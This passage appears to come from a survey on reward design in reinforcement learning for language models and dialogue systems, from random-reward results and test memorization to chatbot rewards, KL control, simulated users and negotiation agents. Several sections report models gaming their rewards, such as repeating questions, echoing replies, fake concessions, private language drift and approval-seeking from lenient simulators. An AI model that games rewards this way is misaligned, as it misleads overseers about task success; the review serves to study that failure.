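Part of the gain may have come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several similar papers, including this one, with official and standardized results. Graphcore Research's summary, *Spurious Rewards*, gives the disputed starting scores as 49.4 and 64.3 percent. Using the higher score reduces the gain from random rewards from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2.

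Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a similar effect in their own runs. The Qwen base models scored much worse with the official chat template than without it, and much of their apparent improvement came from adapting to the template. The researchers also suspected that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark published after the model, Qwen did so in none. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

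*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying layers of the network through which the training appears to activate memorized answers. But some later experiments found that random rewards also help on new problems or in other models, which memorization alone cannot explain. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on others. The model almost never wrote code on those two, so writing code cannot explain the gain.

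#### Clipping and entropy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it, the reverse of the earlier result.

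Clipping did make the model peakier, as entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve either way. As Chen and colleagues recount, Shivam Agarwal's team trained models in 2025 only to lower their entropy, without checking the answers, and reported better reasoning. Ganqu Cui's team proposed that lower entropy goes with better performance in general. Chen and colleagues found no such general relationship. Greater confidence helped when the model already favoured correct answers, but on harder training problems it could reinforce wrong ones, much as the constant reward had done in cross-domain translation.

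They also proved that random rewards do not always increase peakiness. When the model chooses between two tokens and training does not use clipping, small updates lower the expected entropy if the more likely token has a probability below 0.824, and raise the expected entropy if that probability is above 0.824.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If $n$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

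$$\frac{n\,(G - n)}{G}$$

With 16 samples, the formula gives 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A distilled Llama model that was much stronger than the ordinary one improved with random rewards, from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training without clipping broke down. But the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct, and for every $n$ it equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have supplied. It can explain why noise disturbs an accurate model less, but not why the model improves.

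#### The same random rewards, two models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, kept the training data fixed and changed the model. They used two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after it moved to more selective data, including task-focused material. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each source of answers, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems.

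| Source of the answers | Mean gain, earlier version | Mean gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from the same material, so the quality of the sampled answers cannot be the only cause. Since the problems were new, memorized test answers cannot explain it either. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The best run rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run got above 23 percent when they removed it.

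The most striking scores are the best of many runs. One run raised the later version's score from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. Identifying that run requires the correct answers, so random rewards cannot replace a real reward. The averages are better evidence, and they show that random updates can move a model towards something it can almost do already.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The practical advice is less contested. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including an uninformative reward as a control, as BLEUBERI did when training language models on BLEU.

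## Chatbots rewarded for hand-written conversational qualities

Researchers who wanted to use reinforcement learning for open conversation wrote formulas for what makes a reply good, such as asking questions or not repeating oneself, because casual conversation has no test of success comparable to completing a restaurant booking. Two good replies to the same message may also have no words in common, unlike two good translations of a sentence, which usually share some because both have to keep its meaning.

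### Word overlap with a single reply

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) includes an example in which one person suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model replies that a film about Turing is out, which is just as sensible, but its BLEU score is zero.

To find out how often metrics fail like this, Liu's team took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu technical-support chats. They collected five replies to each, ranging from a random line to one written by a person, and volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5. The wide range of quality should have made the test easy. These are the rank correlations with the ratings:

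| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (single words and pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

No metric had a statistically significant correlation on the Ubuntu chats, and the Twitter results make BLEU look better than it is. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, so BLEU-4's correlation came from the smoothing, which lets shorter matches count a little. Removing punctuation and common function words lowered BLEU-2's correlation from 0.36 to 0.20.

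*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) objects that this test scored single replies, and that BLEU is weak at scoring single sentences even in translation. Scoring replies in groups helps. According to *On the Use of Linguistic Features* (2021), a version of BLEU with several human-rated references per conversation reached a correlation of 0.485 with human judgments on groups of 100 replies, but stayed below 0.1 on single replies. This supports using BLEU to compare systems, but not as a reward.

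### Dull replies

Chatbots trained with maximum likelihood tend to answer "I don't know" whatever the user writes, as Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) observed in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. The reply is common in the training data and fits almost any message, while the probability of informative replies is spread over many different sentences.

Their remedy was to choose replies by mutual information, which favours a reply that is more likely after this message than in general. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) gives the formula, here without a bonus for length:

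$$\log p(a \mid x) - \lambda \log p(a)$$

where $x$ is the message, $a$ the reply, and $\lambda$ the strength of the correction. Suppose that after "How old are you?" the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.05 and "I'm 16" a probability of 0.01, but that their probabilities across all messages are 0.02 and 0.0005. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "I don't know" scores −1.04 and "I'm 16" scores −0.80, so the informative reply wins.

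By Bayes' theorem, the same formula equals $(1 - \lambda) \log p(a \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid a)$ plus a constant. The second term measures how well one could guess the message from the reply, which is hard when the reply is "I don't know".

### Three rewards for a good conversation

Mutual information is still measured one reply at a time. In simulated conversations, two copies of such a model could keep saying "See you later" to each other indefinitely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) therefore rewarded replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation. In their formulas, $a$ is the new reply, $v$ is the other speaker's last line, and $u$ is the line before that, by the same speaker as $a$.

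**Ease of answering.** Li and colleagues listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". A line earns more if a fixed maximum-likelihood model is unlikely to answer it with one of them:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8} \sum_{s} \frac{1}{N_s} \log p(s \mid a)$$

where $s$ runs over the eight dull replies and $N_s$ is the number of tokens in each.

**Information flow.** A speaker should add something new each time. The network's encoder turns each line into a vector $h$, and the reward falls as the vectors of a speaker's consecutive lines become more similar:

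$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_u, h_a)$$

**Semantic coherence.** This is a version of mutual information, scaled by length:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a} \log p(a \mid u, v) + \frac{1}{N_v} \log p_{\text{back}}(v \mid a)$$

where $p_{\text{back}}$ comes from a second model that predicts a message from its reply. The total reward is $0.25\, r_1 + 0.25\, r_2 + 0.5\, r_3$.

Training took three stages:

1. Train a model with maximum likelihood on about 80 million examples from film subtitles, with two lines as the input and the next line as the target.
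2. Continue with REINFORCE and a mutual-information reward, using a learned baseline and a gradual schedule like MIXER's.
3. Give one copy of the model an opening message and let it converse with another copy. Score every reply with the three formulas, and update the model with REINFORCE on the total for the conversation. A reply thus gets credit for what follows it. Conversations start at two turns and grow to at most five.

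### What the judges preferred

Li and colleagues compared the result with the mutual-information model. Three crowdworkers judged each of 500 single replies and 200 simulated five-turn conversations:

| Question | New model wins | New model loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

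The individual replies hardly improved, but the conversations as a whole were much better. However, the judges only read these conversations, which were between two copies of the same model, as in training. The study therefore does not show how the chatbot would do with a person who changes the subject or gives an unexpected answer.

An automatic test of conversation length is weaker evidence because it ended a conversation when a speaker gave one of eight listed dull replies or nearly repeated its own last line, and the reward discouraged almost exactly these things. In this test, simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, up from 3.40 for the mutual-information model.

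### The text that would score highest

The ease-of-answering reward favours any line with an obvious answer, as long as that answer is not on the list of dull responses. Questions are the simplest example, and Li and colleagues found that the model tended to end its replies with one. When asked its age, it answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?" A goodbye should also score well, since people normally answer it with another goodbye, but Li and colleagues did not report that the model said goodbye repeatedly.

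A speaker can maximize information flow by changing the subject every turn. The reward rises from 0.11 at a cosine of 0.9 to 4.6 at a cosine of 0.01, and it has no upper limit. The trained model sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic, which Li and colleagues attributed to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition.

Semantic coherence is highest when a message and its reply each make the other almost certain. Replies that echo the message come close to this, as when the mutual-information model got stuck in a loop of answering "See you later" with "See you later." The new model's printed conversations last longer, but one of them still ends with "I don't know what you are talking about" and the near-echo "You don't know what you are saying."

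One failed conversation scored fairly well on all three formulas. Two copies of the model kept asking each other's name and age, always answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". The cycle was three lines long, so no speaker's consecutive lines were alike. Its questions were easy to answer, and each line followed plausibly from the one before. The model's input included only the previous two lines, so it could not detect the repetition.

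Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward cannot cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that the reward should ideally come from people. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li's doctoral thesis, later replaces the formulas with a network trained to tell human replies from generated ones. In *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2016) trained a chatbot on feedback from users. The chatbot offered five replies, the user picked the best or typed a better one, and training made that reply more likely.

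### Limiting how far a reward can move the model

Another approach keeps an imperfect reward but penalizes the model for moving away from what it learned from data. The coherence formula partly did this, because it includes the reply's probability under the fixed starting model, and the mixed loss for summaries had a similar purpose. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used KL control, a more systematic method from control theory. RLHF later adopted the same penalty.

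Let $p$ be the starting model, $q$ the model in training, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. KL control maximizes

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_y q(y) \Big( r(y) - \beta \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \Big)$$

To find the best $q$, move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ gives

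$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}[q \,\|\, q^*]$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. It is zero when $q = q^*$ and lowers $J$ otherwise, so $q^*$ is the optimal policy. This policy is the starting model with each text's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a user asks "How was your weekend?" and the starting model has two possible replies. "Fine, thanks" has a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0. "Great! How was yours?" has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, because it asks a question.

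| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Optimal probability of "Great! How was yours?" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 |
| No penalty | 1 |

For any two texts, the optimal odds are

$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\, e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

Two replies that earn the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other, so the model does not have to converge on a single reply. A string of fragments that starts out a trillion times less likely than a sensible reply needs a reward $27.6\beta$ higher to become equally likely. That is 13.8 points when $\beta = 0.5$, but only 0.28 when $\beta = 0.01$. The penalty protects much less against bad text that is already likely under the starting model.

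### Melodies and molecules

Jaques and colleagues first tested KL control on music. They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then rewarded it for following rules from a composition textbook. The rules included staying in key, resolving large leaps, repeating short motifs, and not playing the same note too often. They scaled the reward with a constant $c = 0.5$, which serves the same purpose as $\beta$.

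The share of notes in overlong repetitions fell from 63 percent to almost zero, and the share of notes in motifs rose from 6 percent to about 70 percent or more. Rules with small rewards had less effect. The penalty for repeating a note too often was 100 points, while the reward for a melody with a single highest note was only 3, and such melodies became rarer.

A version trained only on the rules drifted until the starting model gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as random choice among the 38 possible actions. The versions that also took account of the starting model stayed closer to it. Listeners clearly preferred these versions' melodies to the starting model's, so even a crude set of rules had improved the music. They did not hear the version trained only on the rules, so the study does not show how much worse it sounded.

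One of the successful versions was trained with a reward for text that was probable under the starting model, but without the part of the KL penalty that encourages variety. People liked it about as much as the best version trained with the full penalty. The full penalty is better in theory, but this experiment did not show that people could tell the difference.

A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of letters, shows the limits of the method. The reward favoured valid, drug-like molecules that are easy to make. Jaques and colleagues found that a model could exploit it by repeatedly writing just "N" (ammonia) or a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for both. The final model produced more valid molecules, but they were simple and rich in carbon, and their average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Carbon was already very likely under the starting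 model, so the KL penalty did little to limit the final model's use of it.

### Rewards from users' reactions

Jaques turned to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019). The team put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They trained new chatbots on this fixed collection, so nobody had to talk to an untested chatbot during training.

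The reward was a weighted sum of seven formulas with weights between 0.12 and 0.16. Most of them measured how the user reacted:

- how positive the user's messages were, according to a network that predicts emojis
- whether the mood improved during the conversation
- how long the conversation lasted
- how many words the user wrote
- how often the user typed "ha"
- how close the chatbot's reply was in meaning to the user's message
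- whether the chatbot asked a question, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark

The chatbots learned through Q-learning, in which a network predicts the future reward of each possible next token. The network's training targets include its highest prediction for the following step, so predictions that are too high by chance spread to earlier steps. A chatbot trained in live conversation would try the overrated replies and correct its predictions when the rewards were lower than expected, but one trained only on stored conversations can't test those replies.

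Crowdworkers then chatted with the new chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7. The margins of error are between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

| Training | Quality | Fluency | Relevance to the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 1.91 |
| Q-learning with cautious predictions | 1.85 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 2.38 |
| A smoother variant with a KL penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.31 |

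Without the KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and kept writing until it reached the 30-token limit. The questions are a clear case of metric gaming. The length is harder to explain, because none of the seven formulas directly rewards long replies. It may have come from errors in the predicted rewards, but making the predictions more cautious did not improve the ratings much, while the KL penalty did. With the penalty, the chatbots wrote more natural sentences and became noticeably cheerful and supportive.

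These results show that the penalty prevented damage, but not that the rewards were worth optimizing. The penalized chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the starting model did, but their quality ratings were no higher. Jaques and colleagues thought their formulas did not fully capture what makes a conversation good.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate chatbot on each reward, always with the penalty. The chatbot rewarded for positive sentiment got the highest quality rating, 2.47, and the one rewarded for closeness in meaning got the lowest, 1.93. A chatbot trained on users' up and down votes got 2.14. They concluded that reactions were a better signal than votes, which users seldom gave, but the difference between 2.47 and 2.14 is within the margins of error. Training on a reward did not always increase what it measured. The chatbot trained to elicit more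 words did not get longer messages from new users, and the one trained on laughter mainly became the most supportive.

### Toxicity, repetition and one repeated question

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, again had a chatbot talk to a copy of itself. They started from a model trained on 109,000 Reddit conversations, rewarded it for positive sentiment, questions and closeness in meaning, and penalized it for toxicity and for repeating words from earlier turns. A classifier trained on 160,000 labelled comments scored toxicity.

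Training chatbots against toxicity cut the share of replies with a swear word from 1.5 percent to less than 0.5 percent. Some harmless replies still made no sense. For example, when a user called one of these chatbots an idiot, it answered that it was in its sunroom a lot.

Saleh and colleagues compared ordinary REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of each word, with their own method, VHRL. VHRL also adjusts a vector that the network samples before each reply and that influences the whole sentence. VHRL reduced repetition more, which depends on the reply as a whole. REINFORCE scored higher on the question reward because it soon learned to ask one question over and over.

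| Training on the question reward | Quality | Diversity | Average chat length |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 2.39 | 2.45 | 12.98 |
| VHRL | 3.27 | 4.47 | 11.68 |

Of the ten chatbots compared, the one that repeated a question got the lowest quality rating and the VHRL chatbot got the highest. Both had the same reward, so a reward's effect on a conversation also depends on how thoroughly the algorithm exploits it.

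To make the rewards harder to game, Saleh and colleagues combined all five, with half the weight on avoiding repetition and 5 percent on toxicity. In a second study, the sum of four ratings was 14.27 for the untuned model, 13.84 after REINFORCE and 14.49 after VHRL. One of the four, quality, rose from 2.84 to 2.91 with VHRL. They gave no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

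They also noted that people chatted longer with the VHRL model, 12.84 against 10.94 for the untuned one, and took this as a sign of greater interest. But the longest chats in either study were with the chatbot that kept repeating its question.

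## Dialogue systems trained against simulated users

For tasks such as booking a flight by phone, researchers could reward a dialogue system for the outcome instead of writing a formula to score its replies. But they seldom had enough callers to train on, so they wrote programs to simulate them. Training then depended on a hand-made reward and a hand-made simulated user, and the system could exploit errors in either.

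### A phone booking as a decision process

In the late 1990s, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert were the first to model a conversation between a person and a machine as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action.

*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) used a flight-booking task with four slots to fill: origin, destination, date and time. Each slot is unknown, known or confirmed, which gives $3^4 = 81$ states. In each turn, for each slot, the system can ask for it, confirm it explicitly ("Is that right?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning it while moving on, or leave it out. Including the option of hanging up, there are 256 actions. The reward is −1 for every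 action and +20 for a booking with all four slots confirmed.

A short booking might go like this:

| System's action | Slots known but unconfirmed | Slots confirmed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for both cities | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Mention the cities while asking for date and time | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Ask whether date and time are right | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Hang up | 0 | 4 | −1 + 20 |

The total is 16. A system that asked for all four slots at once, confirmed them together and hung up would score 17. Asking for all four at once is therefore better as long as misunderstandings add less than one turn on average, which depends on the callers.

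To choose actions, the system estimates the future reward $Q(s, a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $P$ describes how callers respond. The system picks the action with the highest $Q$. It decides only what to ask or confirm, and fixed templates supply the wording, so the training cannot produce broken sentences as training on ROUGE did.

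### Learning from real callers

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, estimated $P$ from real phone calls. Their system, NJFun, suggested things to do in New Jersey. In 42 of its states it had two sensible options, such as an open or a restrictive question, or confirming what the speech recognizer had heard or moving on. That makes $2^{42}$ possible policies, about 4.4 trillion. The experiment had four steps:

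1. 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls with assigned tasks, while NJFun chose between its options at random.
2. Each call earned +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise.
3. Singh and colleagues counted how often each action led from one state to another, and computed the best policy for those counts.
4. Another 21 employees made 124 calls to the system with the new policy.

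Task completion rose from 52 to 64 percent, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). A measure that gave partial credit improved significantly, but the callers' own ratings did not change significantly. Ease of use stayed at 3.4 out of 5, and willingness to use NJFun regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72. The 52 percent is a weak baseline because it comes from random choices rather than an expert's design.

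### Fitting the reward to user satisfaction

Callers may care about more than completion. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed finding out how much each factor matters to them:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how often the system and the user exchanged the right information, corrected for chance, and the $c_i$ are costs such as the number of turns. $N$ puts all the measures on the same scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The weights come from a linear regression that predicts users' satisfaction ratings.

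Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users of two train-timetable systems. System A was more accurate, with a mean $\kappa$ of 0.83 against 0.66 for B, but it needed 27 utterances per conversation to repair misunderstandings, compared with 10 for B. The regression gave accuracy a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so B scored higher overall, at 0.44 against −0.44.

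PARADISE was an early step towards learned rewards, although people still chose which measures to include. Once its formula has been fitted to users' ratings, it can score new conversations without further ratings. A learning program can then work backwards from the score of a finished conversation to estimate the value of each earlier choice. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000) explains this method for ELVIS, a system for accessing email by phone.

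Walker and colleagues warned against applying a fitted formula to other systems without testing it. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), formulas fitted on one real system predicted satisfaction much better for a train-schedule service than for a voice-dialling service. The formulas also could not distinguish between groups of users.

### A simulated caller with an agenda

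NJFun could learn from 311 calls because it had few choices to make. The flight-booking task has 20,736 combinations of state and action, and Schatzmann's team used 100,000 simulated conversations to learn each policy. A simulator also lets a system try strategies that no recorded conversation contains.

A new system has no recordings from which to build a simulator. For this case, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, designed one that works with hand-set probabilities. It exchanges meanings, such as "drink = beer", instead of sentences:

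1. The program draws a random goal. The goal has constraints (a bar that serves beer, in the centre) and requests (its name, address and phone number).
2. It turns each constraint into a statement and each request into a question, and stacks them in order with a goodbye at the bottom. This stack is the agenda.
3. In each turn, the simulated user takes one or more items from the top of the agenda. The number is random but usually small.
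4. After the system's reply, the program removes items that no longer matter and puts new ones on top.

If the system mishears the request as one for a wine bar and also asks about the price, the program adds "cheap" to the agenda and places a correction of the drink above it. The simulated user therefore corrects the drink first and mentions the price later.

The reward was again −1 per turn and +20 for success, values that Schatzmann and colleagues called arbitrary. Performance levelled off after about 25,000 simulated conversations. Forty people then tried the system, and it recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations (90.6 percent), even though the speech recognizer had a word error rate of about 30 percent. A crude simulator was evidently enough to train a useful system, but the trial did not compare the policy with any other.

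Other researchers used learned behaviour instead of setting it by hand. In *Learning user simulations for information state update dialogue systems*, Georgila, Henderson and Lemon (2005) trained a model to predict the user's next action from the state of the conversation. In *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, Keizer, Gasic and colleagues fitted the agenda simulator's random decisions to real users. But Rieser and Lemon (2011) wrote in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* that the simulated environments in two studies still had so many hand-made parts that it was hard to tell whether the data had caused the success.

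### Testing a policy on a different simulator

Researchers usually tested a policy on the simulator that had trained it. In 2005 Schatzmann and colleagues checked whether the results were similar on other simulators. They built three from the same 697 recorded conversations. The simplest, the bigram model, chose the user's next action based only on the system's last action. The second, based on Levin's work, modelled how people respond to requests for particular information. The third, based on work by Olivier Pietquin, added a simple user goal, memory and satisfaction. A conversation earned 25 points for each slot filled and 25 more for each slot confirmed, and lost one point for each action.

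The policy trained with the bigram model scored 129.9 on that model and 62.9 on Pietquin's simulator. The best hand-written system scored 108.2 with real callers. In many states the policy only confirmed slots implicitly and asked nothing. The bigram model often generated a reply anyway, because people in the recordings had replied to turns that included an implicit confirmation. Pietquin's simulated user usually stayed silent, and each silent turn lowered the score by one point. Policies trained on the two better simulators still did well on the bigram model.

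But all three policies began by asking for all four slots at once. On average, they asked for more than 90 percent of the unknown slots in each state, whereas the hand-written systems asked for 24 to 43 percent. People are unlikely to answer so many questions together, but none of the simulators reproduced this, so cross-testing could not reveal the fault.

Such failures can occur even when the reward scores every conversation correctly. Training maximizes the average reward over conversations with the simulated user, so if that user makes easy conversations too likely, training can select the wrong policy.

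### Negotiating with a copy

In these systems, the reward affected only the choice of action. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) applied a task reward to a network that generated its own sentences, so training could also change its language.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and scored the value of what they received. Both got zero if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a network to imitate these negotiations, then had it negotiate with another copy and applied REINFORCE, using the final score minus a running average as the reward. A discount of 0.95 per token gave later words more credit.

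When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language. The score depends only on the final division, so nothing in it favours English over a private code that both copies can use. Li and colleagues' self-play chatbots had at least earned part of their reward for replies that were probable under a fixed model. Lewis and colleagues made two changes:

- They froze the partner as the original imitation model, so the learner had to write messages that worked on a model of human language.
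- After every four reinforcement learning updates, they made one maximum-likelihood update on the human negotiations. This limits drift much as a KL penalty does.

They also tested rollouts, a way of planning without further training. The model generates 10 possible messages, simulates five endings of the negotiation for each, and sends the message with the highest expected score.

| Method | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | People's score | Deals reached with people |
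|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Compared with imitation, reinforcement learning scored 1.7 points higher against the simulated partner but 0.4 lower against people. Lewis and colleagues concluded that their trained systems also outperformed imitation with people, but for reinforcement learning alone this is true only if failed negotiations are excluded, in which case it averaged 6.4 points and imitation averaged 6.2. The system that used both methods outscored its human partners mainly because they did worse than people did against the imitation system. The two sides together earned 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 under imitation.

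The simulated partner tended to give in when the system rephrased the same demand turn after turn, but people often walked away with nothing. The system sometimes said "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. The simulated partner seldom objected, because messages that began this way in the human data usually came at the end of a negotiation. The system did succeed with people when it asked for items that were worthless to it, then gave them up as an apparent concession.

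Perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and most of the new sentences were fluent. The two changes had limited the drift in language, but they could not correct the partner's unrealistic tendency to give in.

### Language models as simulated users

Researchers now often instruct a large language model to play the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of a small Qwen assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. The reward was a score from two language-model judges. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a person, and another was the same model after further training on what real users had written to chatbots.

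| Simulator used in training | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Preferred to the original assistant by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The last column comes from a study in which 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side. Training with the role-playing model added 20 points when tested on that simulator but made no detectable difference with people. As in 2005, the policy trained with the more realistic simulator also worked with the less realistic one, but not the reverse. Giving the role-playing model varied personalities helped somewhat on a benchmark of real requests. A larger fine-tuned simulator brought a significant gain, but a larger role-playing model did not.

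Role-playing simulators sometimes work. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a 2025 framework in which a mid-sized open model trained with simulated users beat proprietary models. Tests with real people confirmed the result. But *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a simulator that agrees with the assistant's mistakes can teach the assistant to seek approval instead of completing the task. It proposes training the simulator as well, to make it more like real users.

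Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with people on 165 customer-service tasks. The same assistant succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. One simulator, GPT-4o, was polite in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15 percent for people, and almost never wrote short messages. Four models built to imitate people did not close the gap. Assistants succeeded less often with them than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions, not to realism. Fine-tuning on human conversations may therefore suit open-ended writing, as in Suh's study, better than tasks with many exact details.

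The reward in this benchmark resembles NJFun's, since a program checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. Human users judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement arises because the check cannot distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal under company policy. A later audit found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of the benchmark, and these may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

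## Learning to translate from human ratings

Translation services had a large number of real users, which most dialogue researchers lacked. Facebook, for example, let readers rate a translated post from one to five stars. From about 2015, researchers at Heidelberg University and elsewhere tried to use ratings like these as the reward in place of BLEU. A rating needs no reference translation, and a person who knows both languages can rate a translation much faster than write one.

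### One translation, one score

Researchers call this kind of reward bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A gambler learns what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. In translation, each round goes like this:

1. A source sentence arrives.
2. The system shows one translation.
3. The user gives that translation a score.
4. The system updates its parameters and moves on to the next sentence.

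The user scores only one translation of each sentence and never supplies a correct one. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) calculate in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* that a 20-word sentence drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about $10^{94}$ possible translations.

Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction Under Bandit Feedback*, worked out training objectives for this setting. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, adapted them to neural networks. The main objective is again the expected score, and each rating leads to one REINFORCE update:

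$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\, \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and the baseline $\bar r$ is the average of all scores so far.

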